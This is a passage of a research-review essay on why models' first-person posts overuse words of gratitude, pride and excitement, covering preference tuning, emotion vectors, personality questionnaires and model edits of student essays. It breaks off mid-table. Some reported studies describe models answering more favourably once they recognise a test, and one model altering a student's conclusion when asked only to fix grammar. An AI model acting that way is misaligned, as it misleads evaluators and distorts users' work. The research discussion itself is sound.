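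Most of the fall in conflict, 36 of 39 percentage points, came between the base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers, before preference tuning began. This suggests that the example answers matter more than the raters, but the prompt changed at the same step. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the later versions also received an instruction to act as a fiction writer and continue the story "to its conclusion" in about a given number of words. A model that has to reach a conclusion may start resolving conflicts sooner. *Narrative Flattening* therefore treats this step as a combined effect of the new prompt and the training.

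The three later versions had the same prompt, so the effect of preference tuning is easier to isolate. Preference tuning reduced conflict from 10.6% to 8.4% and cut surprise and curiosity nearly in half, while the share of neutral sentences rose by 8 percentage points. Warmth rose by about a quarter, from 4.5% to 5.7%, as the preference-tuning view predicts. But sadness rose by nearly as much in proportion, from 9.0% to 11.0%, which that view doesn't predict. In this model, preference tuning seems to have favoured calm over intensity more than pleasant feelings over unpleasant ones.

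Post-training shifted other models in the same direction as OLMo, making them less intense. The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity, which was 41% in the human authors' sentences. In the *New Yorker* continuations, post-training reduced this share from 67.6% to 38.9% in Qwen, from 68.4% to 35.3% in Llama and from 55.1% to 32.8% in Gemma. All three ended below the human share, but only OLMo fell far below it, to 20.7%.

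The size of the gap between the model and people also depends on the choice of human writers. In stories from a free self-publishing site, conflict, surprise and curiosity made up only 23.2% of the human sentences. OLMo's final version fell about 6 points short of that, but 20 points short of the figure for *New Yorker* fiction. The tuned model was much closer to the amateur stories, which are probably a better guide to ordinary people's posts than literary fiction is.

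The study provides very little evidence about gratitude, pride and excitement. It counts gratitude as part of warmth and puts pride and excitement in a residual category, which stood at 7.3% for the authors and 7.5% for the final model. Only two of the 1,000 sentences used to test the classifier were labelled as gratitude, too few to show how well it recognises the emotion. Fiction also gives a writer good reasons to include sadness and fear that an introduction on social media does not, so a model could easily write sombre stories and still write grateful posts.

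*Narrative Flattening* cites Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data, not to the pretraining text. The models in Bombieri and colleagues' study also often used the name "Alex". If preference tuning can make a model reuse a name, it could plausibly do the same with a stock phrase such as "a heart full of gratitude", even if the raters didn't especially like gratitude.

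### Summaries that drift towards neutral

Summarising is a useful contrast to fiction because the source text fixes what the summary should express. Krasitskii and colleagues used machine translation to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles in eight languages, first on example summaries and then with a reward model. The tuned models' summaries were more neutral than the sources. In English, the spread of sentiment scores within a text fell from 0.72 in the sources to 0.54 in the summaries, and in Hungarian from 0.64 to 0.40.

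Some of this drift would probably occur with any summariser. Krasitskii and colleagues kept only source texts with a clearly positive or negative tone, so there was little room for the summaries to be more emotional, and a short summary can't express as many different feelings as a long post. Preference tuning seems to have contributed too. In a separate comparison, evidently on a different scale, the spread was 0.210 after training on example summaries, 0.121 after tuning with the reward model, and 0.138 with a method that trains directly on pairs of answers.

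Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the penalty for moving away from the original model. They reason that the penalty suppresses rare words, and that words carrying sentiment are relatively rare. They calculated that the penalty suppressed positive and negative words about equally, with scores of −0.31 and −0.34. When they raised the penalty's weight, β, from 0.05 to 0.2, the spread of sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.44.

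This explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula. The penalty pulls the tuned model back towards the original one, which in the standard procedure is the model trained on example summaries. That model's summaries had more sentiment than the tuned model's, so a higher β should have restored some of it. The measurements may still be correct, but then something other than the pull towards the original model must explain them.

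As a remedy, Krasitskii and colleagues propose weakening the penalty for words that carry sentiment. Reducing it by 30% raised the spread from 0.121 to 0.158, and halving it raised the spread to 0.167. The summaries overlapped with the reference summaries nearly as much as before (36.3 against 36.8 on a standard measure). In personal posts, though, the same remedy could increase the surplus of positive words. Weakening the penalty on emotional words amounts to lowering β for those words, so the reward can make them more or less frequent by a larger amount. If the reward favours gratitude, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the share of grateful endings in the earlier example from 45% to 86%.

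### Emotion representations before and after post-training

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of counting words in its output. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and particular patterns in those numbers correspond to particular concepts.

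To find the patterns for emotions, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who feels that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged its internal numbers for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave an "emotion vector" for each emotion. These vectors affect what the model writes. The vector for "proud" makes words like "proud" and "pride" more probable, and the one for "happy" does the same for "excited" and "excitement".

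Sofroniew and colleagues then measured the vectors in the base model and the post-trained model, at the point just before the assistant's reply. Post-training made the vectors for "enthusiastic", "exuberant" and "playful" less active, and those for "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "sad" more active. This is the opposite of what we would expect if preference tuning simply made models more enthusiastic. The vectors for "spiteful" and "obstinate" also became less active, so intense emotions declined whether they were pleasant or not. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions, with a correlation of 0.90.

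When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version wrote that it was "flattered", while the finished version wrote that this "makes me a bit uncomfortable". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the training pushed the assistant away from both flattering enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

The decline of intense emotions resembles the decline in OLMo's fiction, and in this model it counts against the simple version of the preference-tuning view. It doesn't show how the model would write a post as somebody else, because the researchers found that the vectors reflect whichever character's emotions matter at that point in the text. If Claude wrote as a blind person introducing herself, the vectors would mostly reflect her feelings and not the assistant's. A model could be more subdued when it answers as an assistant and still invent very grateful people. Developers also train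 their assistants differently, so the result may not hold for GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The emotion vectors probably come from human text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes them as inherited from pretraining and reports that post-training affects how they activate. It also suggests choosing pretraining text that shows healthy ways of handling emotion, such as resilience under pressure and composed empathy. If developers did this, a base model's tone would partly reflect their choices, so comparing it with the finished assistant would no longer separate the effects of human text from those of deliberate training.

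*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found similar vectors in Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In both models, the main difference among the vectors correlated closely with how pleasant people rate the emotions, peaking at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. But the study tested both models only after post-training, so it has no earlier stage to compare them with.

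Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions and found that tuning's effect on emotion representations varied by model. Tuning made the emotion vectors much more distinct from one another in Llama 3.2 3B, slightly more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, and no more distinct in Mistral 7B. This isn't evidence that tuning makes models' writing happier, because a model that separates joy from gratitude more clearly doesn't necessarily write about either more often.

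### Personal posts from every stage

None of these experiments examines first-person posts, the kind of text in which "grateful", "proud" and "excited" stood out. To fill that gap, researchers could collect such posts from a model at every stage of its training and count the three words in each set.

A test could use the four versions of OLMo. Each version would receive the first sentence or two of a human post, either an introduction or a request for help, and continue it. The posts should preferably date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that no assistant could have helped write them. *Narrative Flattening* generated all its continuations on four graphics processors, and short posts would take far less computing than thousands of story endings.

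All four versions should receive the same bare text, because the prompt changed at the first step in the fiction study, which makes that step hard to interpret. A tuned model can continue bare text even though it usually gets instructions. In a separate run, the three tuned versions could also answer a persona prompt, to show how much the instruction adds. The sampling temperature should be 1.0.

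Classifiers and word counts miss too much, so people should also score some of the posts for gratitude, pride and excitement, without knowing which stage each post came from.

If the base model already used the three words more often than the people whose posts it was continuing, the surplus would come from the pretraining text. Researchers could look for its origin in the training data for Apertus, which its developers have published. If the surplus first appeared after training on the example answers, a count of "grateful" in those answers would show whether the model had copied their tone. If it appeared only after preference tuning, researchers could then compare the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. A surplus that appeared only with the persona prompt would suggest that the instruction to imagine someone matters more than any single stage of training.

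Outsiders can't run the same test on GPT-4o-mini, the most positive model in Bombieri and colleagues' study, because OpenAI hasn't released its base model.

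## The view that models write what is socially approved

Social desirability might explain why gratitude, pride and excitement stand out in model writing. Human text and preference tuning could both make the writing more positive, but neither explains why it favours these emotions in particular. People generally think better of someone who is thankful and keen than of someone who complains. If models write what others would approve of, the people they invent should be thankful and keen more often than real people are.

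The view that models write what is socially approved combines three claims, which predict different things about "grateful", "proud" and "excited". One is that a model may answer as if somebody were judging it. If so, "grateful" and "excited" should become more common whenever a prompt looks like a test of character, whoever the persona is. The effect on "proud" is harder to predict, because pride can come across as confidence or boasting.

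A model may instead imitate how people present themselves in public. People announce new jobs and thank their supporters on social media, so a good imitation would use words of gratitude, pride and excitement more in a social media post than in a private diary. But it would use them only as often as people do in their public posts.

Overcorrection applies only to personas from stigmatised groups. It predicts extra pride when the persona is blind or Black, because pride counters long-standing stigma, but it doesn't predict extra gratitude or excitement when the persona is described only as "a person".

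### Personality questionnaires

Most of the evidence that models answer as if they were being judged comes from questionnaires. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models, now several generations old, a 100-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits. People generally approve of all five except neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood.

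Salecha and colleagues varied how many personality-test questions a model saw at once, starting a new conversation for each batch. A single question gives little sign that it comes from such a test, while 20 together make it obvious. GPT-4's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed as follows.

| Trait | One question at a time | 20 questions at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
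| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change equals 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers shifted about as much with one question at a time as with five at once. This suggests that the change with 20 questions isn't only due to a model keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. Negating every question more than halved the shift but didn't remove it, so the shift can't be due entirely to a habit of agreeing with whatever the question says.

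Recognising a test evidently doesn't determine how far a model's answers move. Given five questions from a personality survey, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all identified the source more than 90% of the time. But going from one question to ten moved GPT-4's answers by 1.06 standard deviations, and those of the two versions of Claude 3 by only 0.62 and 0.29.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with preset personality profiles. It answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

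The models rated 60 statements separately and also compared them in 30 pairs of almost equally desirable statements. One pair was "Get excited by new ideas", which scores 8.33 out of 9 for desirability, and "Rarely get irritated", which scores 8.32. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied these scores. Their ratings of a sample of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with people's, which eases the concern that using models to score desirability is circular.

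When the models rated statements separately, telling them to impress shifted their answers in the approved direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When they chose between two equally flattering statements, the shift was statistically significant in only four. Someone trying to look good can agree with every flattering statement, but gains nothing by picking one from a matched pair. The paired format is less precise because it yields half as many answers, but many of the shifts were also close to zero.

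The experiment shows that current or fairly recent models can identify the approved answers and give them on request, but not that they do so unasked. When the models were told to answer honestly, their scores generally followed the assigned profiles, so a detailed description of an anxious person can produce anxious answers. A persona prompt such as "a person" has no such detail. A social media post also resembles the list more than the pairs, because it can express gratitude, pride and excitement together.

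### Whether questionnaire answers predict free writing

Models' questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how their writing differs. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and compared 25 models' answers with their replies to ordinary requests. 151 people rated some of the replies. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these human ratings at 0.09 on average. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of three models acting as judges, so the raters weren't simply guessing.

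One of Contreras's measures, the use of exclamation marks, has some bearing on tone. Models that described themselves as more responsive and engaged used, if anything, fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41, though the margin of error just includes zero).

But these correlations only test whether models that score higher on the questionnaire also score higher in their writing. If all 25 models leaned equally towards approved answers in both, the correlation could still be zero. So Contreras's results are a good reason not to predict a particular model's tone from a questionnaire, but they don't rule out a bias that all the models share.

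Other studies find that the connection between questionnaire scores and behaviour depends on which behaviour is tested and in what setting. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable, which sharply raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found a much closer match between scores and behaviour when the questionnaire was specific and the behavioural test came in the same conversation. When the test came in a separate conversation, the match disappeared for giving in to users but remained for honesty.

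There is some evidence that this carries over to social media posts. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), models played people with extreme levels of a trait, and software that estimates personality from text could detect the trait in the status updates they wrote. But those models were explicitly instructed to do so, like the ones that Okada and colleagues told to make a good impression.

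*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which models rarely reported less socially approved values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but expressed them in response to indirect prompts. If writing follows the same pattern, the surplus of positive words should be largest when a model has to describe someone's character outright, as in a social media introduction, and smaller in a story about a missed bus.

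### Imitating people in public

Pagan and colleagues found more positive emotion in models' replies than in people's replies to the same messages, so accurate imitation can't fully explain the difference.

Models that imitate people could still write more positively than people do if they reproduced the most typical post rather than the full range. Suppose seven in ten people introduce themselves cheerfully and the other three grumble or joke. A model that always writes a cheerful introduction has copied the most common kind, but its posts are more cheerful on average than people's.

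Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found this kind of narrowness in *Expressing Social Emotions*. They gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, a survey that 598 people had taken in an earlier study. The survey asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions in four everyday situations. The models answered as a European American, a Mexican or a Chilean, 190 times for each prompt. For the European American persona, the models' answers were about as varied as if they had used 2.8 points of the scale equally often, compared with 4.9 for people.

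The survey distinguishes "engaging" emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, which connect people, from "disengaging" ones, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. European Americans reported expressing disengaging emotions more strongly, but all six models showed the opposite pattern when playing European Americans. The models also favoured pleasant engaging emotions over unpleasant ones by a wider margin than people did.

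Friendly feelings are among the most socially approved, so this result fits the social desirability view fairly well. Its bearing on the three words is less clear, because the survey doesn't include gratitude or excitement and groups pride with the emotions that the models played down. It also collected ratings rather than prose.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then asked the models to choose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion. For the European American persona, five of the six models still preferred the engaging one, choosing it between 54% and 69% of the time, while Gemini chose it 45% of the time. Unlike Okada and colleagues, they hadn't matched the options for desirability, so the preference might reflect social approval of engaging emotions or simply a mistaken picture of European Americans.

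The low ratings for pride seem to conflict with the frequent use of "proud" in the posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected. The two studies may concern different kinds of pride, such as pride in a promotion, which sets a person apart, and being "a proud member of the blind community", which connects her with others. Counting the words that follow "proud" would show which kind models write about more often.

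### Flattering stereotypes

The first evidence for overcorrection concerned race and gender. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of people from five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They used the distinctive-word score to find the words that set each group apart from white or male personas. In GPT-4's descriptions, "proud", "passionate" and "heritage" were typical of Latino and Latina personas, and "strength" and "resilience" of Black ones. VADER rated none of the main distinctive words as negative.

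The compliments weren't evenly distributed. A Black woman described by GPT-4 feels "love and pride" for the hair she calls a crown, while a white man mentions that he burns if he isn't careful with sunscreen. Among GPT-3.5's distinctive words, "independent" appeared only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black personas. Cheng and colleagues suspect that such words result from attempts to reduce bias, because each attributes to a group something society has historically denied it. Overcorrection of this kind would produce the uneven pattern and would make pride in particular common.

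Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with ones that Black and white Americans wrote, about themselves or an imagined person, in response to one of the same prompts. The models used more words from a list of racial stereotypes than people did, but only favourable ones, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. This is further evidence against simple imitation, although the people were anonymous crowd workers, who have less reason to please their readers than someone writing a public profile.

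However, the models also gave positive descriptions of personas from groups that needed no defence. GPT-3.5's descriptions averaged 0.93 on VADER, where the maximum is 1. White personas made up a fifth of them, so they must have averaged more than 0.6 even if all the others scored 1. Overcorrection may explain some of the pride but not the whole surplus of positive words, as with the generic persona in Bombieri and colleagues' study.

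The difference may have more to do with plot. Bombieri and colleagues found that the generic persona's posts usually just recounted a pleasant day, such as one with a hike or a good meal, and largely lacked the progression from challenge through growth to acceptance. The models seem to have told stories of triumph mainly about disabled people.

Models don't overcorrect in everything they write about disability, either. Bombieri and colleagues cite *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (Bombieri and Rospocher, 2025), in which models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 filled in demographic questionnaires as disabled people. The profiles were stereotypical, with low incomes, limited education and low satisfaction with life. A model can therefore assign hardship to a disabled person on a form but leave it out of her social media post, which suggests that the kind of text matters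 as well as the persona.

### How approval could enter through training

The social desirability view is compatible with the preference-tuning view. Social desirability describes which answers people favour, and preference tuning is one way for a model to learn to give those answers.

Han and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They gave personality questionnaires to six small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and to their base versions. The tuned models reported more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism, all of which are socially approved. Han and colleagues estimate that openness rose by about 1.5 standard deviations, but they took this figure from a logistic regression coefficient, which doesn't measure a difference in standard deviations, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. The base models' answers also varied more.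 Erratic answers tend to average out near the middle of a scale, so part of the change may mean only that tuned models are better at filling in questionnaires.

Raters' instructions could also encourage overcorrection. Cheng and colleagues found that, among the criteria OpenAI had published for rating answers, the closest to stereotyping was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". A rater applying it would penalise an insult to blind people but not a flattering cliché about their courage. Cheng and colleagues caution that the criteria were published for different models from the ones they tested, so the connection is only a plausible guess. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference tuning rewards friendly signals to the user, but they didn't compare models before and after tuning.

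The social desirability view is hard to test, though, because what counts as approved depends on who is approving. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training made representations of enthusiasm less active in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A defender of the view could reply that Anthropic's raters approve of restraint, but if any tone can count as approved after the fact, no result could count against the view.

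To test whether models write what is socially approved, researchers need to measure approval before they look at the models' writing. The desirability scores that Okada and colleagues collected allow a rough check. They fit the shortage of negative feelings, since "Often feel blue" scores 1.63 and "Get stressed out easily" 1.93, out of a maximum of 9. The scores fit excitement less well. "Remain calm under pressure" scores 9, above "Get excited by new ideas", yet in Bombieri and colleagues' comparison with Reddit, the distinctive-word score is 9.64 for "excited" and only 2.22 for "calm". This comparison is imperfect, because staying calm in a crisis isn't the same as describing a calm evening, and common words get higher distinctive-word scores. Still, if models simply wrote whatever people approve of most, we might expect their characters to be calmer and less excited.

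### Changing the audience

A more direct test would keep the persona and the day's events the same and change only the stated reader. People and models would write about the day in a private diary, a message to a close friend, an anonymous post and a public profile under their own name. The table illustrates possible results with invented rates of "grateful" per 10,000 words.

| Writer | Public profile | Private diary |
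|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 1 |
| A model that imitates people accurately | 4 | 1 |
| A model that adapts to the audience but has a surplus everywhere | 8 | 2 |
| A model that ignores the audience | 8 | 8 |

The ratio between the two columns shows whether a model's tone changes with the audience as people's does, and the difference between the rows shows whether the model still uses the word more often than people do. Both could be true, as in the third row. Imitation would then explain why the model's tone changes, but not why it uses "grateful" twice as often as people for both audiences.

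A model that ignored the audience named in the prompt might have a fixed habit of writing positively, or it might be writing for the user, who will read even a "private" diary. To tell these apart, half of the prompts could add that psychologists will use the text to assess the writer's personality. If this addition made the diary more grateful and excited, it would support the claim that models answer as if they are being judged. Each prompt should start a new conversation, as in Salecha and colleagues' study, so that a model can't compare the versions and guess the purpose of the test.

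Running the test with both a blind persona and "a person" would also measure overcorrection. If models overcorrect, they should use "proud" more often for the blind persona than for "a person", perhaps even in the diary, where there is nobody to reassure.

The word "diary" could skew the results, because some people keep gratitude journals and models have surely learned from text about them. Asking for "notes that nobody else will read" would be safer. Collecting private notes from people is harder, since they may edit them if they know researchers will read them. Participants could instead write on their own devices, where a program would count the words and send researchers only the totals.

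## What the tone does to personal narratives

Overusing words like "proud" and "grateful" can also change the kind of story a post tells. Bombieri and colleagues found a storyline of challenge, growth and acceptance in the posts that models wrote as disabled people, while the posts written as "a person" mostly described a single pleasant day. Many of the disabled Reddit users describe ongoing trouble and draw no lesson from it.

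The distinctive words partly match the storyline of challenge, growth and acceptance. Compared with Reddit users, the models' disabled personas overuse "challenge" (4.42), "journey" (10.39), "growth" (2.79), "embrace" (6.49) and "acceptance" (3.93). But compared with the generic persona, "a person", they overuse only "struggle" (4.72), "embrace" (2.45) and "acceptance" (3.46), and "growth" (4.81) is more typical of the generic persona. The counts are therefore stronger evidence for the challenge and acceptance parts of the storyline than for growth.

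### Three excerpts

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote one of the published examples as an autistic person. The excerpt opens like a leaflet, with the statement that autism "manifests in a few key ways". The next two sentences list loud noises, certain textures and bright lights. The narrator then describes needing quiet time after seeing people, "even if I enjoyed them", and explains that this isn't a dislike of people. Both remarks reassure readers who might otherwise feel rejected. After a cut, the post changes direction with "But I'm also incredibly proud of who I am." It then presents autism as a source of "unique perspectives and talents" and lists three of them. In the last two sentences, the narrator says the post is meant to share experiences, advocate for autistic rights and meet others, and invites readers to help create a more inclusive world.

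At least in the parts that Bombieri and colleagues print, the narrator goes from difficulty to pride with only the word "but" in between, and no event, person or decision that could have brought about the change. Because of VADER's rule for "but", a post also scores higher when hardship comes before pride than when the same sentences are in the opposite order.

A post from r/autism starts in nearly the same way, but Gemini's narrator finds particular things overwhelming, while this writer is "in a constant state of being overwhelmed by everything". The writer describes being close to a meltdown "at all times" and repeatedly shutting down, then refuses to talk to anyone, go anywhere or do anything. Even a simple task "stresses me the hell out". The post then returns to shutting down, which the writer wants to do at just the thought of the task. At the end of the excerpt, the writer is "not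 really depressed", only irritated by the entire world, "basically", and seems to be looking for the right name for the feeling without quite finding it.

Like the model's text, this excerpt describes no specific events, but the Reddit user doesn't claim to have overcome their difficulties.

Gemini, writing as "a person", described a "jam-packed day" that starts with "super energizing" yoga. The narrator then tackles a mountain of laundry, "the never-ending battle", although "battle" is otherwise more typical of the disabled personas (3.49). A few hours go to a freelance project, with fingers crossed that it gets approved. The evening brings a delicious pasta dinner, a favourite podcast and a sunset, which the narrator calls a "Perfect ending to a perfect day." The narrator closes by promising readers more about their life, and perhaps some recipes. They praise nearly every activity, and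 nothing disturbs the day. The only uncertainty is whether the client will approve the project, which the narrator mentions in half a sentence with an exclamation mark.

Bombieri and colleagues identified these story types by reading the posts but didn't have annotators classify them, so the share of posts that follows each type is unknown. The two Gemini examples also seem to answer different requests, one for experiences of disability and the other for the day's activities. But differences in the requests can't easily explain the whole contrast, because all but one of the requests were the same for both kinds of persona.

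A simpler explanation is that a story of overcoming needs something to overcome, and only the prompts for disabled personas supplied it. If so, a prompt for "a person who has just lost their job" should produce the same storyline.

People do sometimes write about growth. The Reddit user who had hated every blind schoolmate came to see that they were really angry at themselves. That insight is unflattering and concerns something specific the writer did. The narrator of the Gemini post about autism learns nothing that would embarrass anyone.

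### When a model revises someone's writing

A model asked to polish a story may change its tone. The closest evidence comes from argumentative essays, not memoirs. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and an expert's feedback on each. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revised the first drafts, and the paper compared these revisions with the students' own second drafts.

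| Change from the first draft | General revision by models | Revision by students |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words | up 37–54% | usually under 5% |
| Negative words | up 24–38% | usually under 5% |
| Adjectives | up 57–90% | usually under 5% |
| Pronouns | down 40–60% | usually under 5% |

Positive and negative words both increased, so the ratio of positive to negative words rose much less than their total, by about 11% at the midpoint of each range. Some of the increase in both kinds of words may not reflect emotion. The researchers counted words with EmoLex, which treats both "benefit" and "risk" as emotional words, so an essay that weighs benefits against risks more formally would gain words of both kinds without becoming more heartfelt.

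The loss of pronouns may matter more for personal stories. Pronouns fell by 31–56% even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. The essays also lost some of their writers' humour and opinions. One student remarked that self-driving cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future*, and Gemini replaced the film with "futuristic fiction". Another student doubted that America was ready, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku kept the conclusion that America isn't ready but wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which is more positive about self-driving cars and contradicts that conclusion.

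Removing "I think" from an essay can leave its argument intact, but a memoir is about the person writing it. A model might therefore keep more of the first-person pronouns when it edits a memoir, or it might still turn "My sister came over" into a sentence about the value of family. Only a test on personal stories could show which it does.

The same researchers also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let a randomly chosen 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. Compared with people who didn't have the model, these heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about equally satisfied with them. Their essays also had about half as many pronouns. People who only consulted the model, or ignored it, wrote essays much like those of people without it. Participants chose how much to use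 the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

Software influenced the tone of people's writing before ChatGPT. In a 2018 experiment, people wrote restaurant reviews with predictive text, which suggests words or phrases as the user types. Those who saw positive suggestions wrote more positive reviews. In a dissertation that draws on this work, Arnold (2020) concludes that biases in predictive text's training data could bias what people write. He also reports that suggesting whole phrases made writing more predictable than suggesting single words. A chatbot can supply an entire post, so its influence could be greater, though the 2018 experiment used much simpler technology.

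A University of Warwick analysis from December 2025 found that student writing has also become more positive since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It covered 4,820 student reports, totalling 17 million words, and found the change whatever the reports were about. Matthew Mak, the study's first author, links this to ChatGPT's tone. But the study followed whole cohorts and did not measure individual students' use of AI. Some students may have used a chatbot to write or revise their reports, others may have picked up its tone from reading, and some of the change could have nothing to do with AI.

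### Relationship stories and a narrower range

A model can also make stories more alike without making them happier. Kim (2026), in *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives*, compared posts people wrote between 2012 and 2023 with 1,000 texts by GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025. He scored each text from 0 to 10 for narrative complexity and for what he calls affective intensity. He then plotted the scores and measured the area of the smallest outline without dents that enclosed all the points. The area for the model's texts was 58.7. Random sets of 1,000 human posts averaged 99.5, or 1.70 times as much.

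Kim explains in *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)* (2026) that the second score is VADER's score, rescaled from its usual range of −1 to +1 to a range of 0 to 10. A despairing post therefore scores near 0, a neutral one 5, and a delighted one near 10, so the score doesn't measure intensity in the usual sense.

This undermines some of Kim's labels. He uses "collapse" for posts with high intensity and very little narrative structure, a pattern the PLOS ONE paper connects with people who struggle to organise their thoughts under emotional strain. But these posts average 9.95, or about +0.99 on VADER, so they are evidently full of pleasant words. The group Kim describes as low in emotion averages 0.19, or about −0.96 on VADER, so its wording is extremely negative.

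Length probably accounts for part of the difference in area, because it affects the complexity score as well as VADER's. The complexity score adds up words such as "but" and "because" without dividing by the length of the text. The human posts averaged 460 words, while Kim limited the model to 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, so it couldn't match the longer human posts. The model's texts also all came from one prompt template, while the people were writing about their own troubles. Finally, the outline runs through the outermost points, so a few unusual texts can greatly enlarge it.

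Kim's figures don't show that the model was more positive than people, either. Its wording was milder at both ends, much like the calmer fiction that OLMo wrote after preference tuning. Kim sorted the texts into three bands by the gap between the two scores. The model averaged 8.6 and people 9.7 in the band with the most positive wording, and 1.9 and 0.5 in the band with the most negative wording.

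Kim told Dolan (2026, *A new study mapped 350,000 relationship stories and found a communication style*) that the test of one model is a baseline and can't be used to judge all models. He also worries that AI systems will miss people who express distress through restraint. The concern is sensible, but his scores can't show whether it is justified, because a restrained post about a painful breakup might use words as pleasant as those in a contented post about a good marriage.

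*Robust to Which Measure?* (Kim, 2026), an essay about a later study of the same posts, describes another problem with a single score. When a story contains both very positive and very negative sentences, they can cancel out, and the whole story looks neutral. A story by someone who is proud of a new job and terrified of losing it could therefore score about the same as one by someone who feels very little. The correlation between complexity and the strength of emotion was −0.06 with a measure that let the sentences cancel, and 0.19 or 0.22 with measures that preserve the emotional strength of each sentence.

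### When hardship disappears

"Inspiration porn" usually praises disabled people's courage and effort. Bombieri and colleagues explain the objection that such portrayals reduce a person to a symbol and draw attention away from the barriers that made so much effort necessary. If a story about a wheelchair user celebrates her determination to climb the steps of a library, readers may not ask why the library has no ramp.

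GPT-4o-mini's blind persona, who hopes to "educate, inspire, and share my journey", comes close to this description. Gemini's autistic narrator fits it less clearly, because advocating for autistic rights makes a demand on society as well as encouraging the reader. Bombieri and colleagues note that words such as "community" and "inclusion" are central to disability advocacy. Although a single post about pride can be realistic, a collection in which nearly everybody sounds like this is unrealistic, especially if almost nobody in it has trouble paying the rent.

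Leaving out hardship does the most practical harm when people treat the models' posts as data. Suppose a city council asks a model to write as a thousand disabled residents describing their lives. If the answers resembled the posts in Bombieri and colleagues' study, the council would learn a lot about acceptance and very little about debt, insurance or unemployment. It might then pay for an awareness campaign instead of the help residents needed with their bills.

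Developers of mental health software could make a similar mistake by testing a tool for detecting severe depression on the models' posts. Those posts might contain no severe cases, since the classifier in Bombieri and colleagues' study found none.

The size and even the direction of the error in simulated answers depend on the task, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that simulated people are always too happy. When models played patients in medical interviews, they expressed more fear and sadness than the actors did, and when they filled in questionnaires as disabled people, they reported low incomes and little satisfaction with life. A survey team would have to check the simulated answers against real people's answers to the same questions, and collecting those would reduce its need for the simulation.

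### Replies to someone in distress

A cheerful reply can also hurt someone who has told a painful story. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reply whose positive tone doesn't fit what the person needs. A dismissive reply implies that the person is overreacting. A minimising reply plays down the problem with generic advice, such as telling a burned-out student to drink more water. An unrealistic reply promises that everything will work out.

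The researchers took 379 posts from Reddit forums about grief and stress, which they call severe concerns, and 366 from forums about general advice and uncertain romantic relationships, which they call mild. For each post, they compared the highest-ranked human reply with one from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model released in September 2024.

| Type of reply | Mild: people | Mild: model | Severe: people | Severe: model |
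|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 11.9% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 15.4% |
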